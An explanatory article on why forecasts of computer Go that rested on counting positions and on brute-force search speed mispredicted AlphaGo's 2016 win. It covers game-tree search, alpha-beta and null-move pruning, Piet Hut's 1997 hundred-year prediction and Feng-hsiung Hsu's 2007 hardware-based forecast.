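# Why forecasts based on brute-force search mispredicted computer Go

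## Go, game search and two ways to measure the size of a game

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence research on programs that play the board game Go. The game began in China more than 2,500 years ago, and tens of millions of people know how to play it, most of them in East Asia. Programs overtook the best human players of Othello, checkers and chess during the twentieth century, but people stayed ahead in Go until March 2016. That month AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals of his generation, by four games to one. Many forecasters had expected this to happen much later, some as much as a century later. They often reasoned from the size of the game, counted in positions or lines of play, and from how fast a computer could search through them.

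### The game, its ranks and the Elo scale

Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19×19 grid, with Black first. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. To prevent endless capture and recapture, a player may not recreate an earlier position, though rule sets differ on how far back this ban reaches. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who has surrounded more territory wins, and White usually gets a few points, called komi, as compensation for moving second.

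Go beginners start at around 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan, and amateur ranks then go up to about 7 dan. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan. Each amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before play begins. A 3-dan who gives a 1-dan two stones should win about half the time. Professional ranks are much closer together, and generally no more than two or three stones separate the lowest from the highest. Nobody calibrates the ranks worldwide, so a 2-kyu in one country may be a 5-kyu in another.

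The Elo scale, which comes from chess, replaces ranks with a number computed from results. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game (a win counts 1, a draw one half) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Equal players get 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91. Go federations have adapted the formula to their own players, so an Elo figure means little without the list it comes from. European ratings put amateur ranks 100 points apart, a gap for which the chess formula predicts 64% wins. The European curve is steeper and gives a 1-kyu about 71% against a 2-kyu. The American system gives the 1-kyu 83%.

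### Minimax, evaluation functions and pruning

A program that plays by looking ahead builds a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply is a further branch. Game programmers call one move by one player a ply. If the program could follow every branch to the end of the game, it could work out the result of best play. In chess or Go it can't, so it stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a rule that gives a position a numerical score without playing the game out.

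Minimax is the procedure for carrying those numbers back up to the root. Suppose that Black is to move and has three moves, A, B and C, and that White has three replies to each. The evaluation function scores the nine positions that result, with higher numbers better for Black:

| Black's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worth to Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
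| B | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

White will pick the reply with the lowest score, so A is worth 5 to Black, B is worth 3 and C is worth 2. Black therefore plays A. In a deeper tree, the program works from the bottom level up, taking the minimum where White is to move and the maximum where Black is. If every position has b moves and the program searches d plies deep, it has to score b^d positions, which is 3^2 = 9 in this example.

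Some of that work is unnecessary. After scoring White's three replies to A, the program has established that Black can get 5. It then scores White's first reply to B, which holds Black to 3. The other two replies could only lower B's value, and B is already worse than A, so the program skips them. It also drops C after the first reply there scores 2. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, reaches the same move and value here after scoring five positions instead of nine. Alpha is the score that Black has already secured elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the score to which White can already hold Black. A branch whose value must fall outside those bounds can't change the choice of move.

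The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it examines C first, then B, then A, and starts with White's weakest reply each time, it can never stop early and scores all nine.

With perfect ordering, the program still has to establish two things to be sure that the root is worth exactly 5. It must show that Black can get at least 5, which takes one good move at each of Black's turns but has to cover every White reply. The choices then multiply only on White's plies, which are half of the total, so this proof needs about b^(d/2) final positions. It must also show that White can hold Black to 5, which takes one good reply at each of White's turns against every Black move, and that is about b^(d/2) positions again. In the example the first proof uses the row for A and the second uses the column of first replies, and they share the 5 in the corner. Marsland (1986),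 in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives the exact minimum, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975:

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round d/2 up and down if d is odd. For b = 3 and d = 2 this is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

By halving the exponent, perfect pruning lets a program look about twice as far ahead for the same work. An average chess position has about 35 legal moves, so searching eight plies means examining 35^8, or about 2.3 trillion, positions without pruning and about 3 million with perfect pruning. An average Go position has about 250 legal moves, so eight plies means about 1.5 × 10^19 positions without pruning and 7.8 billion with perfect pruning. Even with perfect pruning, searching 3 million positions in Go is enough for four plies but well short of enough for five.

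Real programs don't reach the minimum, but chess programs get fairly close by trying captures first and by using a shallow search to order the moves for a deeper one. In early simulations on trees with random scores, which give no basis for ordering the moves, the number of positions examined was closer to b^(0.72d). Brute-force search, helped by pruning, made computers strong at chess. The most famous example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its tree selectively, came to Go only in 2006.

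Tree search depends on useful scores for the positions where it stops. In chess, a crude evaluation function works tolerably well. It counts the pieces, then adjusts for things like mobility, pawn structure and king safety. But it can still go badly wrong at the edge of the search. Marsland describes an example of what programmers call the horizon effect. Black's queen is lost whatever happens, but Black can delay the capture by giving up pawns. An eight-ply search might conclude that four pawns have saved the queen, because the capture now falls just beyond the depth at which the program stops searching.

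Go has no measure of a position as simple as counting pieces. A big group of stones may be an asset or may already be dead, and finding out which can take a long calculation. Go was therefore hard for alpha-beta programs both because the search tree was wide and because they evaluated the positions at the bottom of it poorly, but a count of moves measures only the tree's width.

### Counting positions and lines of play

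The usual definitions of a game's size come from *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994), a Maastricht doctoral thesis that surveyed fifteen games. State-space complexity is the number of legal positions that players can reach from the start of the game. Game-tree complexity is the number of positions on the bottom level of a full search from the opening position. This search includes every legal move at every level and goes just deep enough to settle the opening position's result. Nobody can compute game-tree complexity for chess or Go, so Allis approximates it as b^d, where b is the average number of legal moves and d is the average length of a tournament game.

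Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show the difference. Each of its nine squares is empty, a cross or a nought, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements. Only 5,478 of them are legal, since players alternate and stop once somebody has three in a row. The estimate for the game tree is 9 × 8 × 7 × ... × 1 = 362,880. The tree is much larger because each position appears in it once for every order of moves that leads there.

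For chess, Allis assumed 35 moves per position and 80 plies per game, and 35^80 is about 10^123. He put the number of positions at 10^50. The computer scientist John Tromp later estimated it at about 4.8 × 10^44 in *John's Chess Playground*. His forum post on the chess count explains that he drew 2 million positions at random and determined for each one whether a legal game could lead to it. Allis's figure was about 200,000 times too high, but the error did not affect how well chess programs played.

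The number of legal Go positions is known exactly. There are 3^361 ways to mark each point as empty, black or white, or about 1.7 × 10^172, and an arrangement is legal if every group has at least one liberty. On a 2×2 board, 57 of the 81 arrangements are legal. On the full board only about 1.2% are, and *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives the total, a 171-digit number of about 2.08 × 10^170. There are too many positions to list, so the program that counted them sweeps across the board one point at a time. For the part already covered, it keeps only what affects the rest: the colours along the border, which of those stones still lack a liberty, and which of the stones without liberties belong to the same group. It then counts how many partial boards share each kind of border. The program still had to handle up to 363 billion kinds of border, and Tromp had to borrow a computing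 cluster for the largest boards.

The usual game-tree figure for Go is far less certain. Allis assumed 250 choices per move and games of 150 moves, and 250^150 is about 10^360. But in a collection of some 50,000 professional games, the average length was 211 moves, and 250^211 is about 10^506. *A Googolplex of Go Games* (Walraet, 2016) cites a common estimate of 10^800, which assumes 100 choices per move and a maximum of 400 moves. These estimates differ from one another by factors larger than the size of the chess tree. The number of games the rules permit, including those no sensible player would play, is a separate quantity. Even the 2×2 board, which has only 57 positions, allows 386,356,909,593 games.

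### Solving a game, playing it perfectly and beating people

A forecast that computers will "master" Go could refer to several different achievements. One is solving the game, which at minimum means proving what result best play leads to from the opening. Such a proof may not help anyone play. In the board game Hex, the first player must have a winning strategy, since draws are impossible and an extra move can never hurt, but this argument doesn't identify any of the strategy's moves. Allis calls such a game ultra-weakly solved. He reserves plain "solved" for games with a known strategy that secures the result for either side and that a good computer can carry out in a few minutes per move. Without the time limit, chess would arguably count as solved, because searching the full tree would produce perfect play, even though no computer can complete the search.

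Perfect play in the full sense requires knowing the right move in every legal position of a game, including positions that arise only after a player has blundered. Allis calls such a game strongly solved, and his examples include tic-tac-toe and many chess endgames.

Beating the best humans requires much less than perfect play, because they make mistakes too. The program only has to make fewer mistakes than they do, or less serious ones.

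State-space complexity is most relevant to perfect play, since one way to play perfectly is to store the right answer for every position. Allis estimated that the disks of 1994 limited this method to around 10^11 positions. Game-tree complexity is relevant to solving a game by searching forward from the opening. Ideal pruning reduces the number of positions to search to roughly the square root of the tree's size, which for Go is still about 10^180. Either number is good evidence that nobody will solve 19×19 Go by exhaustive search.

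As a guide to anything else the two numbers are much less reliable, as the thesis's own estimates show.

| Game | Positions | Game tree | Programs in 1994, according to Allis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine men's morris | 10^10 | 10^50 | Solved in 1993 |
| Checkers | 10^18 | 10^31 | Close to the human world champion |
| Othello | 10^28 | 10^58 | Stronger than the best humans |
| Chess | 10^50 | 10^123 | Between 100th and 150th in the world |
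| Go-moku | 10^105 | 10^70 | Solved in 1992 |
| Go | 10^172 | 10^360 | 8 to 10 kyu, weak club level |

Go-moku, or five-in-a-row on a 15×15 board, has vastly more positions than chess. Allis still solved it on eleven workstations outside office hours, because the first player can force a win through chains of threats and the program could ignore nearly everything else. The finished proof for the basic version of the game contains 138,790 positions. Programs can play a game at champion level long before anyone solves it. Othello programs had played at the level of the human champion since 1980, yet Allis thought the chances of a solution in the near future "extremely remote". Checkers programs were challenging for the world title in the early 1990s, but the game was not solved until 2007.

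The forecasters who looked at size had some reason to. Among the unsolved games in the table, programs do tend to be weaker at larger games, because a wide tree limits how deep an alpha-beta program can look, and most strong programs in 1994 used alpha-beta search. But the link holds only as long as programs get their strength from that kind of search. Backgammon was already an exception. Its tree branches about as widely as Go's once dice rolls are counted, yet TD-Gammon, a neural network that trained on 1.5 million games against itself and looked three plies ahead, lost to a former world champion by only 40 points to 39.

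When Tromp announced the exact count of Go positions in January 2016, a member of the computer Go mailing list asked whether it gave a useful clue to how hard the game would be to solve. Tromp answered, "No clue, literally" (*Number of Go positions computed at last*, 2016). He replied "Zip. Nada." when asked what the count could teach people who write Go programs.

Allis blamed the weakness of Go programs on their inability to learn from experience as humans do, not just on the size of the tree. He pointed out that human players face the same 250 legal moves but consider only a few, because they have learned which shapes are good and which groups are likely to live. A novice learned enough of this in a few hundred games to beat the best program of 1994. Allis expected humans to stay ahead in Go for at least another decade, "if not for much longer".

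## The 1997 forecast of a hundred years

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the journalist George Johnson wrote a New York Times article on why people would long remain ahead of computers in Go. Its best-known line came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast at Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," Hut told him, and it might take even longer. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than nineteen years later. When Johnson asked for his reaction, Hut replied, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction." Johnson reported this in a second Times article, which the Deccan Herald reprinted.

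Johnson expected a long wait for two reasons. Go has so many possible continuations that speed, Deep Blue's main advantage, would not be nearly enough. A decent Go program would also need to recognise subtle patterns and draw on intuitive knowledge, which he called the hallmark of human intelligence. Hut's own argument was that a reasonably intelligent person who took up the game could beat all the programs of the day within a few months.

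If size is the obstacle, a forecaster can work out a date from the growth in computing speed. Hardware trends are little help if the obstacle is judgement, because the date then depends on when somebody finds a way to give a program judgement. Hut's comparison with beginners shows how much the programs had to improve, but forecasting a date also requires some idea of how fast they were improving.

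Go programs did not seem to be improving much. Allis had put the best ones at 8 to 10 kyu in 1994. In August 2002, a user called mykej started a thread about a newer Times article on the technology forum Slashdot, *NYT Story On Go Programs And AI*. In it, David Erbach put the strongest programs at slightly better than 10 kyu, a level that more than 80% of the entrants at the US Go Congress exceeded. The two men may have used different scales, so the programs may have improved somewhat. Still, someone who saw no improvement in eight years had a reason for pessimism unrelated to the number of positions.

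### How long brute-force search would take

Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, or 6.3 × 10^15 a year. Suppose that a computer had to list every legal Go position within a year. There are 2.08 × 10^170 of them, so it would have to be about 3.3 × 10^154 times as fast as Deep Blue. That is roughly 2^513, which means 513 doublings of speed. At eighteen months per doubling, the wait is 770 years. For a game with N positions, the formula is

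years = 1.5 × log₂(N / (6.3 × 10^15)).

One way to test this calculation is to apply it to games that computers have already won. Deep Blue's victory at chess is one case. Another is Othello, in which Michael Buro's program Logistello beat the world champion 6–0 in 1997 (Tsan-sheng Hsu, *Games solved*, 2013).

| Game | Positions | Doublings | Years from 1997 | What programs achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
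| Othello | 10^28 | 41 | 61 | Beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go, 9×9 | 1.04 × 10^38 | 74 | 111 | Won some games against professionals before 2015 |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10^44 | 96 | 144 | Beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go-moku | 10^105 | 296 | 444 | Solved in 1992 |
| Go, 19×19 | 2.08 × 10^170 | 513 | 770 | Beat a top professional in 2016 |

For chess, the calculation gives a date around 2141, but a computer beat the world champion in 1997, the year from which the count starts. For go-moku, it gives a date more than four centuries after a computer solved the game outright.

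Hut's estimate of a hundred years can't have come from a calculation like this. In a century, computer speed would double about 67 times, making a computer some 10^20 times faster. In a year, that machine could list only about one in every 10^134 legal Go positions. No computer could ever finish the list, because the positions far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe and there would be nowhere to store them.

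A more sensible calculation is how long it would take for computers to look as far ahead in Go as they can in chess. A reader in mykej's thread quoted the 2002 Times article as saying that a Go computer would need about 30,000 years to match what Deep Blue could do in three seconds. That is a ratio of about 3 × 10^11, or 38 doublings, which would take 57 years and end around 2059. But if the ratio assumes a search without pruning, perfect pruning reduces it to its square root, about 560,000, which takes only 19 doublings and ends around 2031. The Times article did not present the figure as a forecast, and added that the obstacles were deeper than processing power, because Go programs also had trouble evaluating positions correctly.

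Brute-force arithmetic would have badly mispredicted even when somebody would count the legal positions. In 1994 several people wrote programs that tried every arrangement of stones and checked whether it was legal. The largest board for which anybody published a count was 4×5, which has 1,840,058,693 legal positions. Tromp and Farnebäck estimate that a week of computing would have been enough for 5×5, while 6×6 would have taken over 10,000 times as long. The full board has 336 more points than a 5×5 board, and each extra point triples the number of arrangements. To count the full board in a week by the same method, computers would have needed to double in speed another 533 times, which would have taken 800 years.

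The exact count took 22 years. Les Fables explained the point-by-point method behind it online in 2000, and the final computation used over 250,000 processor-hours. Hut helped by offering Tromp his institute's computing cluster for the 18×18 board in 2014, and the institute's machines later did some of the work on the 19×19 board.

### Size as a guide to difficulty

Allis's solution of go-moku had already shown that a game with far more positions than chess, about 10^59 times as many on the figures in Hsu's lecture, could be much easier to solve. Renju, a version of go-moku that forbids the first player certain moves, has about as many positions as go-moku, and János Wágner and István Virág solved it in 2000. Both games have much smaller game trees than chess. In the 2002 survey of solved games that Hsu was lecturing on, Jaap van den Herik, Jos Uiterwijk and Jack van Rijswijck concluded that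 game-tree complexity matters more than state-space complexity for solving a game.

The size of the tree doesn't predict the order in which games were solved either. Nine men's morris has a much larger tree than checkers, yet researchers solved it more than a decade earlier because it has few enough positions for a computer to examine and store. So a game can be solvable by one method but not another. The survey therefore sorted games into four categories, according to whether the number of positions and the tree were each large or small, and matched the categories to methods. Games with few positions had mostly been solved by brute force, and games with small trees by methods that used knowledge of the game, such as the search for threats in go-moku. *Solving Games*, a later review of twenty articles, goes further and ties a game's solvability to the solving techniques available for it instead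 of its size.

Go on a 9×9 board is a better test of Hut's forecast because it tests how well programs play. The small board has 1.04 × 10^38 legal positions, nearly five million times fewer than Tromp's estimate for chess. Chess programs passed the world champion in 1997, but according to the encyclopaedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, programs before 2015 had won at most a fraction of their 9×9 games against professionals. If the number of positions determined difficulty, computers should have mastered 9×9 Go before chess.

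Programs played better on a 9×9 board than on the full board, so size makes some difference within a single game. Its effect can't be isolated by comparing different games, because too much else changes. For instance, positions on a 9×9 Go board are still much harder to score than chess positions.

Participants in the 2002 thread estimated how few of the legal moves good players consider. One wrote that a Go master considers about four opening moves out of hundreds, while a chess player has only 20 to choose from but needs to understand at least six of them thoroughly, with perhaps six more possible. Erbach gave a higher estimate for Go of a dozen plausible moves per turn in a game of 220 plies. That makes a tree of 12^220, or about 10^237, compared with Allis's 10^360. Leaving out the implausible moves shrinks the tree by more than 120 orders of magnitude, but it is still far too large for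 exhaustive search.

### The difficulty of judging a position

The argument from judgement is older than the 1997 article. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, introduced Go to readers of New Scientist in January 1965 with *The Mystery of Go* (Good, 1965). He expected Go to be even harder than chess to program, and he did not count positions to reach that view. He wrote that the principles of Go were "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess" and depended more on judgement. Strong players often couldn't explain convincingly to a beginner why one move was better than another. They might call a move good because it looked influential, or bad because it was too timid or too close to the enemy. A computer could use such remarks if somebody turned them into precise quantities, but hardly anybody had made progress with that.

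Good also compared games by his own measure, the number of distinguishable grades of player. He counted about thirty grades in Go, with odds of two to one between neighbouring grades, and about three in the children's game of Boxes. He thought Boxes was complex too, but had too few general principles for people to get much better at it. On this view, Go is deep because there is so much to learn, which a count of positions doesn't measure.

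One of Good's examples, the ladder, shows why Go positions are hard to score. White threatens to capture a black group, Black escapes by adding a stone, and this repeats in a zigzag across the board. On an empty board, Black runs out of room and loses the whole group. In Good's diagram, one extra black stone in the ladder's path reverses the outcome, and White has to hurry to protect its own stones. An evaluation function that looks only at the area around the threatened group will therefore get some of these positions badly wrong.

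According to Erbach, even a weekend player may need to picture a ladder 50 plies long, and can do it in a few seconds. The player follows one forced line and ignores the rest of the board. A search of all moves to that depth would have to score around 10^60 positions even with perfect pruning. If a program stops after eight plies, its evaluation of whether the group will escape is a guess. Programmers could write a special routine for ladders, but they also had to decide when the program should use it.

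Ladders are only the simplest case of stones affecting one another at a distance. Another Slashdot commenter described the obvious shortcut of dividing the board into regions, working out each fight separately and adding up the results. It fails because there are many ways to win or lose a local fight, each with different effects on the other regions. Professionals have a feel for these effects that programmers didn't know how to model. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, was still making much the same point in January 2016. In Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*, he said that players size up a position by a complicated process that nobody had yet "worked out how to replicate in computers."

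This argument was a much better account of what Go programs lacked than the argument from size, but it still gave no grounds for predicting a hundred years. Programs' inability to judge positions implies a distant date only if that ability will be slow to arrive. One reason to expect this was that experts couldn't put their knowledge into words, which made it hard to write down as rules. Good had already suggested an alternative. He wrote that for a computer to play a reasonable game, it was necessary to formalise the principles of strategy "or to design a learning programme." A program that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to explain them. AlphaGo's networks learned this way, half a century after Good's article, though Good gave no date and did not say how such a program might work.

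Another reason was the belief that only something close to human intelligence could play Go well. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, held a mild version of this belief. He said in the 2002 Times article that a strong Go program would teach researchers more about making computers think like people than a strong chess program would (quoted in the Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future*, 2002). Johnson had gone further in 1997, writing that the defeat of a human champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming "as good as the real thing." On that assumption, a forecast about Go is a forecast about human-level AI, and a hundred years seems much less odd.

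Johnson gave up the assumption in his second article in 2016, where the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that AlphaGo could only recognise patterns on a Go board and could not transfer its skill even to a similar game with different rules. Programs did need something like a player's eye for good shape, but they could get it without the rest of human intelligence.

### Other forecasts and some dissent

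Hut was an enthusiast from another field, but specialists were pessimistic too. David Levy, a chess master who had made a £500 bet on the future of computer chess in 1968, correctly predicted that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. He recalls in the Huffington Post's *The Games Computers Play* that he then told "anyone who would listen" that programs would reach world-champion level in about 2035. His date was nineteen years too late, and Hut's was at least eighty years too late. Some researchers claimed that computers would never beat the best players.

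People who worked on game programs also made forecasts for fixed dates. In 1990 Allis, van den Herik and Bob Herschberg predicted how strong programs would be at a range of games in 2000. The 2002 survey did the same for 2010. Both sets of forecasts, which Hsu reproduces, used a scale on which "grandmaster" means able to beat most human players, "world champion" means equal to the best, and "over champion" means definitely stronger than the best.

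| Game | 1990 forecast for 2000 | Forecast for 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Over champion | Solved |
| Othello | Over champion | Solved |
| Chess | World champion | Over champion |
| Go, 9×9 | Grandmaster | World champion |
| Go, 19×19 | Amateur | Amateur |

The forecasters expected programs to be weaker at 9×9 Go than at chess in both 2000 and 2010, even though 9×9 Go has fewer positions, so they evidently weren't ranking games by state-space complexity. They were right about chess in 2000 and checkers in 2010, but too optimistic about 9×9 Go and about Othello, which nobody had solved by 2010.

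For the full board they predicted amateur level in both 2000 and 2010, and they were right both times. Hsu puts the best programs at amateur 1 dan in 2010. But "amateur" covers everyone from beginners to about 7 dan, so the forecast was hard to get wrong. A program could climb through most of the ranks in Go without any change showing in the table. In an editorial for the journal of the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), van den Herik wrote that slow, step-by-step progress would go on until at least 2010, "and for Go even longer."

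One participant in the Slashdot thread doubted that Go was a special case. He or she remembered people saying 25 years earlier that chess had too many combinations for brute force, that great play was too intuitive, and that players could not describe what they did. People had said similar things about bridge 10 years earlier. The commenter thought Go only looked harder because fewer people had worked on it. Chess had taken decades of concentrated work by some of the world's best programmers, and nobody could compare the two games until Go had received as much. Other readers replied that programmers in Japan, and to some extent China, had already put considerable work into Go and still thought it much harder. The sceptic offered no date, and the history of chess gave no reason to expect a quick result. But a forecast for Go depended on how many good people would work on it and what they would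 try, and nobody could estimate that from the number of positions or the speed of Deep Blue.

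## The 2007 forecast that faster hardware would crack Go

In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, used Deep Blue's speed to estimate when a machine could play Go at world-champion strength. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that this was possible within ten years, and that the machine would work by brute force, as Deep Blue had. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol eight and a half years later, within the time Hsu had forecast, but it combined neural networks with a selective search and examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue.

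Hsu argued partly by analogy with chess programs. Early researchers wanted programs to examine only the moves that made sense to a human. By Hsu's account, this kept every program at or below the level of a typical keen tournament player until the late 1970s. Then David Slate and Larry Atkins of Northwestern University succeeded with Chess 4.x, which examined all the legal moves. Hsu wrote that the leading Go programmers of 2007 all belittled brute force, much as chess experts had forty years earlier.

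### How Deep Blue got its strength

Hsu began designing chess hardware as a student at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. He had seen Belle, a Bell Labs machine that played at the level of a national master, and wondered what would happen if somebody made it a thousand times faster. The eventual result was Deep Blue, which had 480 custom chips, each able to search up to 2.5 million positions a second. Together they could in theory search 1.2 billion positions a second, but they lost time communicating and waiting for work, so the machine sustained about 200 million.

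Deep Blue typically looked 12 plies ahead in every variation, and 40 or more in a few selected lines. With Hsu's figure of 38 moves per position, searching 12 plies without pruning means examining 38^12, or about 10^19, positions. Hsu estimated that alpha-beta pruning reduced this to about 4 billion, which Deep Blue could search in 20 seconds. A tournament game allows about three minutes per move, which left time for the deeper lines and for the extra positions that imperfect move ordering adds.

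Hsu thought Deep Blue's evaluation function was probably no better at judging a single position than a middling amateur, but searching deeper made up for this. Each extra ply raised a brute-force chess program's rating by 200 to 300 points, enough to win about four games in five against the shallower version. Slate and Atkins saw the effect when they moved their program to a supercomputer. They had rated it at 1400 to 1600, but it won a tournament among players rated 1800 to 2000. Hsu plotted rating against search depth in the slides for *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, a talk about his chip. He said the nearly straight line first made him believe that a machine could conquer chess.

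Speed alone wasn't enough for Deep Blue to beat Kasparov. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu recalled that his team at first cared only about speed, but found when they tried to beat Kasparov that "you really need to put the intelligence in". After losing the 1996 match, they brought in the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who played the machine daily and looked for its weaknesses. Among other things, he taught them that lining up rooks behind a closed file and opening it at the best moment can be better than occupying a file that is already open. The team built a bonus for this into the chip. The evaluation function ended up with about 3,000 terms.

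Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, and Toshinori Munakata thought that this knowledge explained most of the machine's improvement between the two matches. In their part of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), they pointed out that Deep Blue had only doubled in speed. They estimated that pruning left it with four or five effective choices per ply, so doubling the speed deepened its search by less than about half a ply. By Hsu's figure for rating points gained per ply, that would add about 90 to 150 points. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched all said that it played in a qualitatively different way.

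Even in chess, Deep Blue combined fast search with a great deal of expert knowledge. Hsu acknowledged in 2007 that better evaluation and more selective search had also raised Deep Blue's rating, but his calculations for Go dealt almost entirely with search.

### Null-move pruning and the width of the tree

Hsu assumed 200 choices per move in Go, so a 12-ply search without pruning would examine 200^12, or 4 × 10^27, positions. Perfect alpha-beta pruning reduces this to roughly 200^6, or 6.4 × 10^13, which would have taken Deep Blue 3.7 days per move. Hsu proposed using null-move pruning to reduce the search time further.

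The idea is to test whether a position is so good for the player to move that the opponent would never have allowed it. Suppose a program is examining a line in which it has just won the opponent's queen and the opponent has replied. The program now passes, which gives the opponent two moves in a row, and searches what follows less deeply than it would after an ordinary move, perhaps six plies instead of eight. If the program still stands well after giving away a turn, it assumes that some real move would be at least as good and stops examining the position.

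The null-move test takes little computation. With perfect alpha-beta pruning, searching two plies less deeply cuts the work by a factor of about 38 in chess and 200 in Go. The program can also apply the test recursively inside the reduced search. Alpha-beta pruning can't go below the minimum amount of search that Knuth and Moore proved, because it verifies that every branch it drops is irrelevant. According to the programming site Mediocre Chess, null-move pruning goes below that minimum by dropping branches that merely look bad enough. As a result, it sometimes drops a branch that matters.

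Null-move pruning fails in chess when a player would be safe if passing were legal but must make a damaging move. Hsu noted that this can't happen in Go, where players may pass. He wrote that recursive null-move pruning, together with alpha-beta, "appears to" cut the number of effective choices to the fourth root of the number of moves. For Go that is 200^(1/4), or about 3.8, compared with the square root of 38, or about 6.2, for chess with alpha-beta alone. A 12-ply Go search would then need 200^3, or 8 million, positions, which Deep Blue could have searched in a twenty-fifth of a second.

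Deep Blue never used the technique, even though Murray Campbell, one of the technique's inventors, was on the team. A participant in the forum thread *Automated Discovery of Search Extensions* quotes Hsu's explanation that the technique was hard to combine with singular extensions, the extra-deep searches that Deep Blue made in certain critical lines. The forecast that Deep Blue's approach would master Go therefore depended on a technique that Deep Blue had not used.

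### The cost of judging each position

Hsu knew that the machine would also have to evaluate the positions it reached, which meant determining which groups of stones were alive, or safe from capture. He estimated that determining this for one group takes a search of 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions. A typical game may have more than ten such groups on the board at once, and the status of one can affect its neighbours. In the worst case these numbers multiply, so a single evaluation for ten groups would require searching (10^6)^10, or 10^60, positions.

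His answer was to store results and reuse them. A human player works out once whether a group is alive, then remembers the answer until something nearby changes. Chess programmers had tried something similar, called the "method of analogy". Participants in jshriver's thread *Deep Blue rehash and a possible Deep Go* (2007) traced it to a book by former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik and to the Soviet program Kaissa. A program using this method stores a sequence of moves with a map of the squares it depends on. When a similar position comes up elsewhere in the search tree, the program reuses the conclusion if nothing on the map has changed.

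In chess this made the tree three or four times smaller, but the bookkeeping slowed the program by the same factor. The maps also filled up quickly, because chess pieces act across the whole board. Hsu expected better results in Go, where most fights stay in a small area and a change on the far side of the board often makes no difference. With caching, he thought it "conceivable" that a full evaluation would take no more searching than one life-and-death problem, or 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions.

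### A machine a million times as fast

Hsu's hardware estimate multiplied three factors of 100. He thought a single chip made with the 45-nanometre process, then just entering production, could be over 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue. Connecting 480 of these chips would increase the speed by at least another factor of 100, after allowing for losses like those in Deep Blue. Ten more years of Moore's law, with speed doubling about every eighteen months, would increase it by a further factor of 100. The result is a million times Deep Blue's speed, or 2 × 10^14 positions a second.

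Faster hardware would let the machine build a search tree as large as Deep Blue's and examine up to a million more positions to evaluate each position at the bottom of the tree. Hsu reasoned that if top Go players calculate about as deeply as top chess players, the machine should play Go as well as Deep Blue played chess.

The table applies his figures to a 12-ply search on the million-fold machine, with perfect move ordering throughout.

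| Pruning | Positions to judge | Cost of judging each | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta and null-move | 8 × 10^6 | 1,000 | 0.00004 seconds |
| Alpha-beta and null-move | 8 × 10^6 | 1,000,000 | 0.04 seconds |
| Alpha-beta only | 6.4 × 10^13 | 1,000 | 5 minutes |
| Alpha-beta only | 6.4 × 10^13 | 1,000,000 | 3.7 days |
| Alpha-beta and null-move, but caching fails | 8 × 10^6 | 10^60 | 10^45 years |

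If both of Hsu's techniques worked as well as he hoped, there was no need to wait ten years. The first two hardware steps alone would give 2 × 10^12 positions a second, enough to finish the search in the second row in four seconds. Hsu partly recognised this. His "gut feeling" was that a trillion positions a second would be enough with some optimisation, and that students could build such a machine from reprogrammable chips. But if null-move pruning failed and each evaluation took a million positions, the machine would need to be about 1,800 times faster still to move in three minutes. That would take another sixteen years of Moore's law, until around 2033. If caching failed, hardware would never become fast enough. The hardware trend was the best-supported part of the forecast, but it mattered much less than whether pruning and caching worked.

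### What Go programmers had already tried

Go programmers discussed the article on their mailing list that October, in Shriver's thread *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go* (2007). Several of them had already tested null-move pruning. Erik van der Werf had tried it, including the recursive version, in his program Magog, where it shrank the tree significantly but "consistently made the program play weaker". Magnus Persson's program Viking searched deeper with it but never seemed to get stronger, though he said his code might have had a bug.

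The usual explanation was that the reduced search after a pass misses slow threats. In chess, losing a piece soon changes the material count, but a weakness in Go may do its damage much later, and an evaluation function that can't detect it will score the pass as safe. Don Dailey, another programmer on the list, found it ironic that the technique worked less well in Go than in chess, even though its underlying assumption was much sounder in Go, where a pass is nearly always a bad move.

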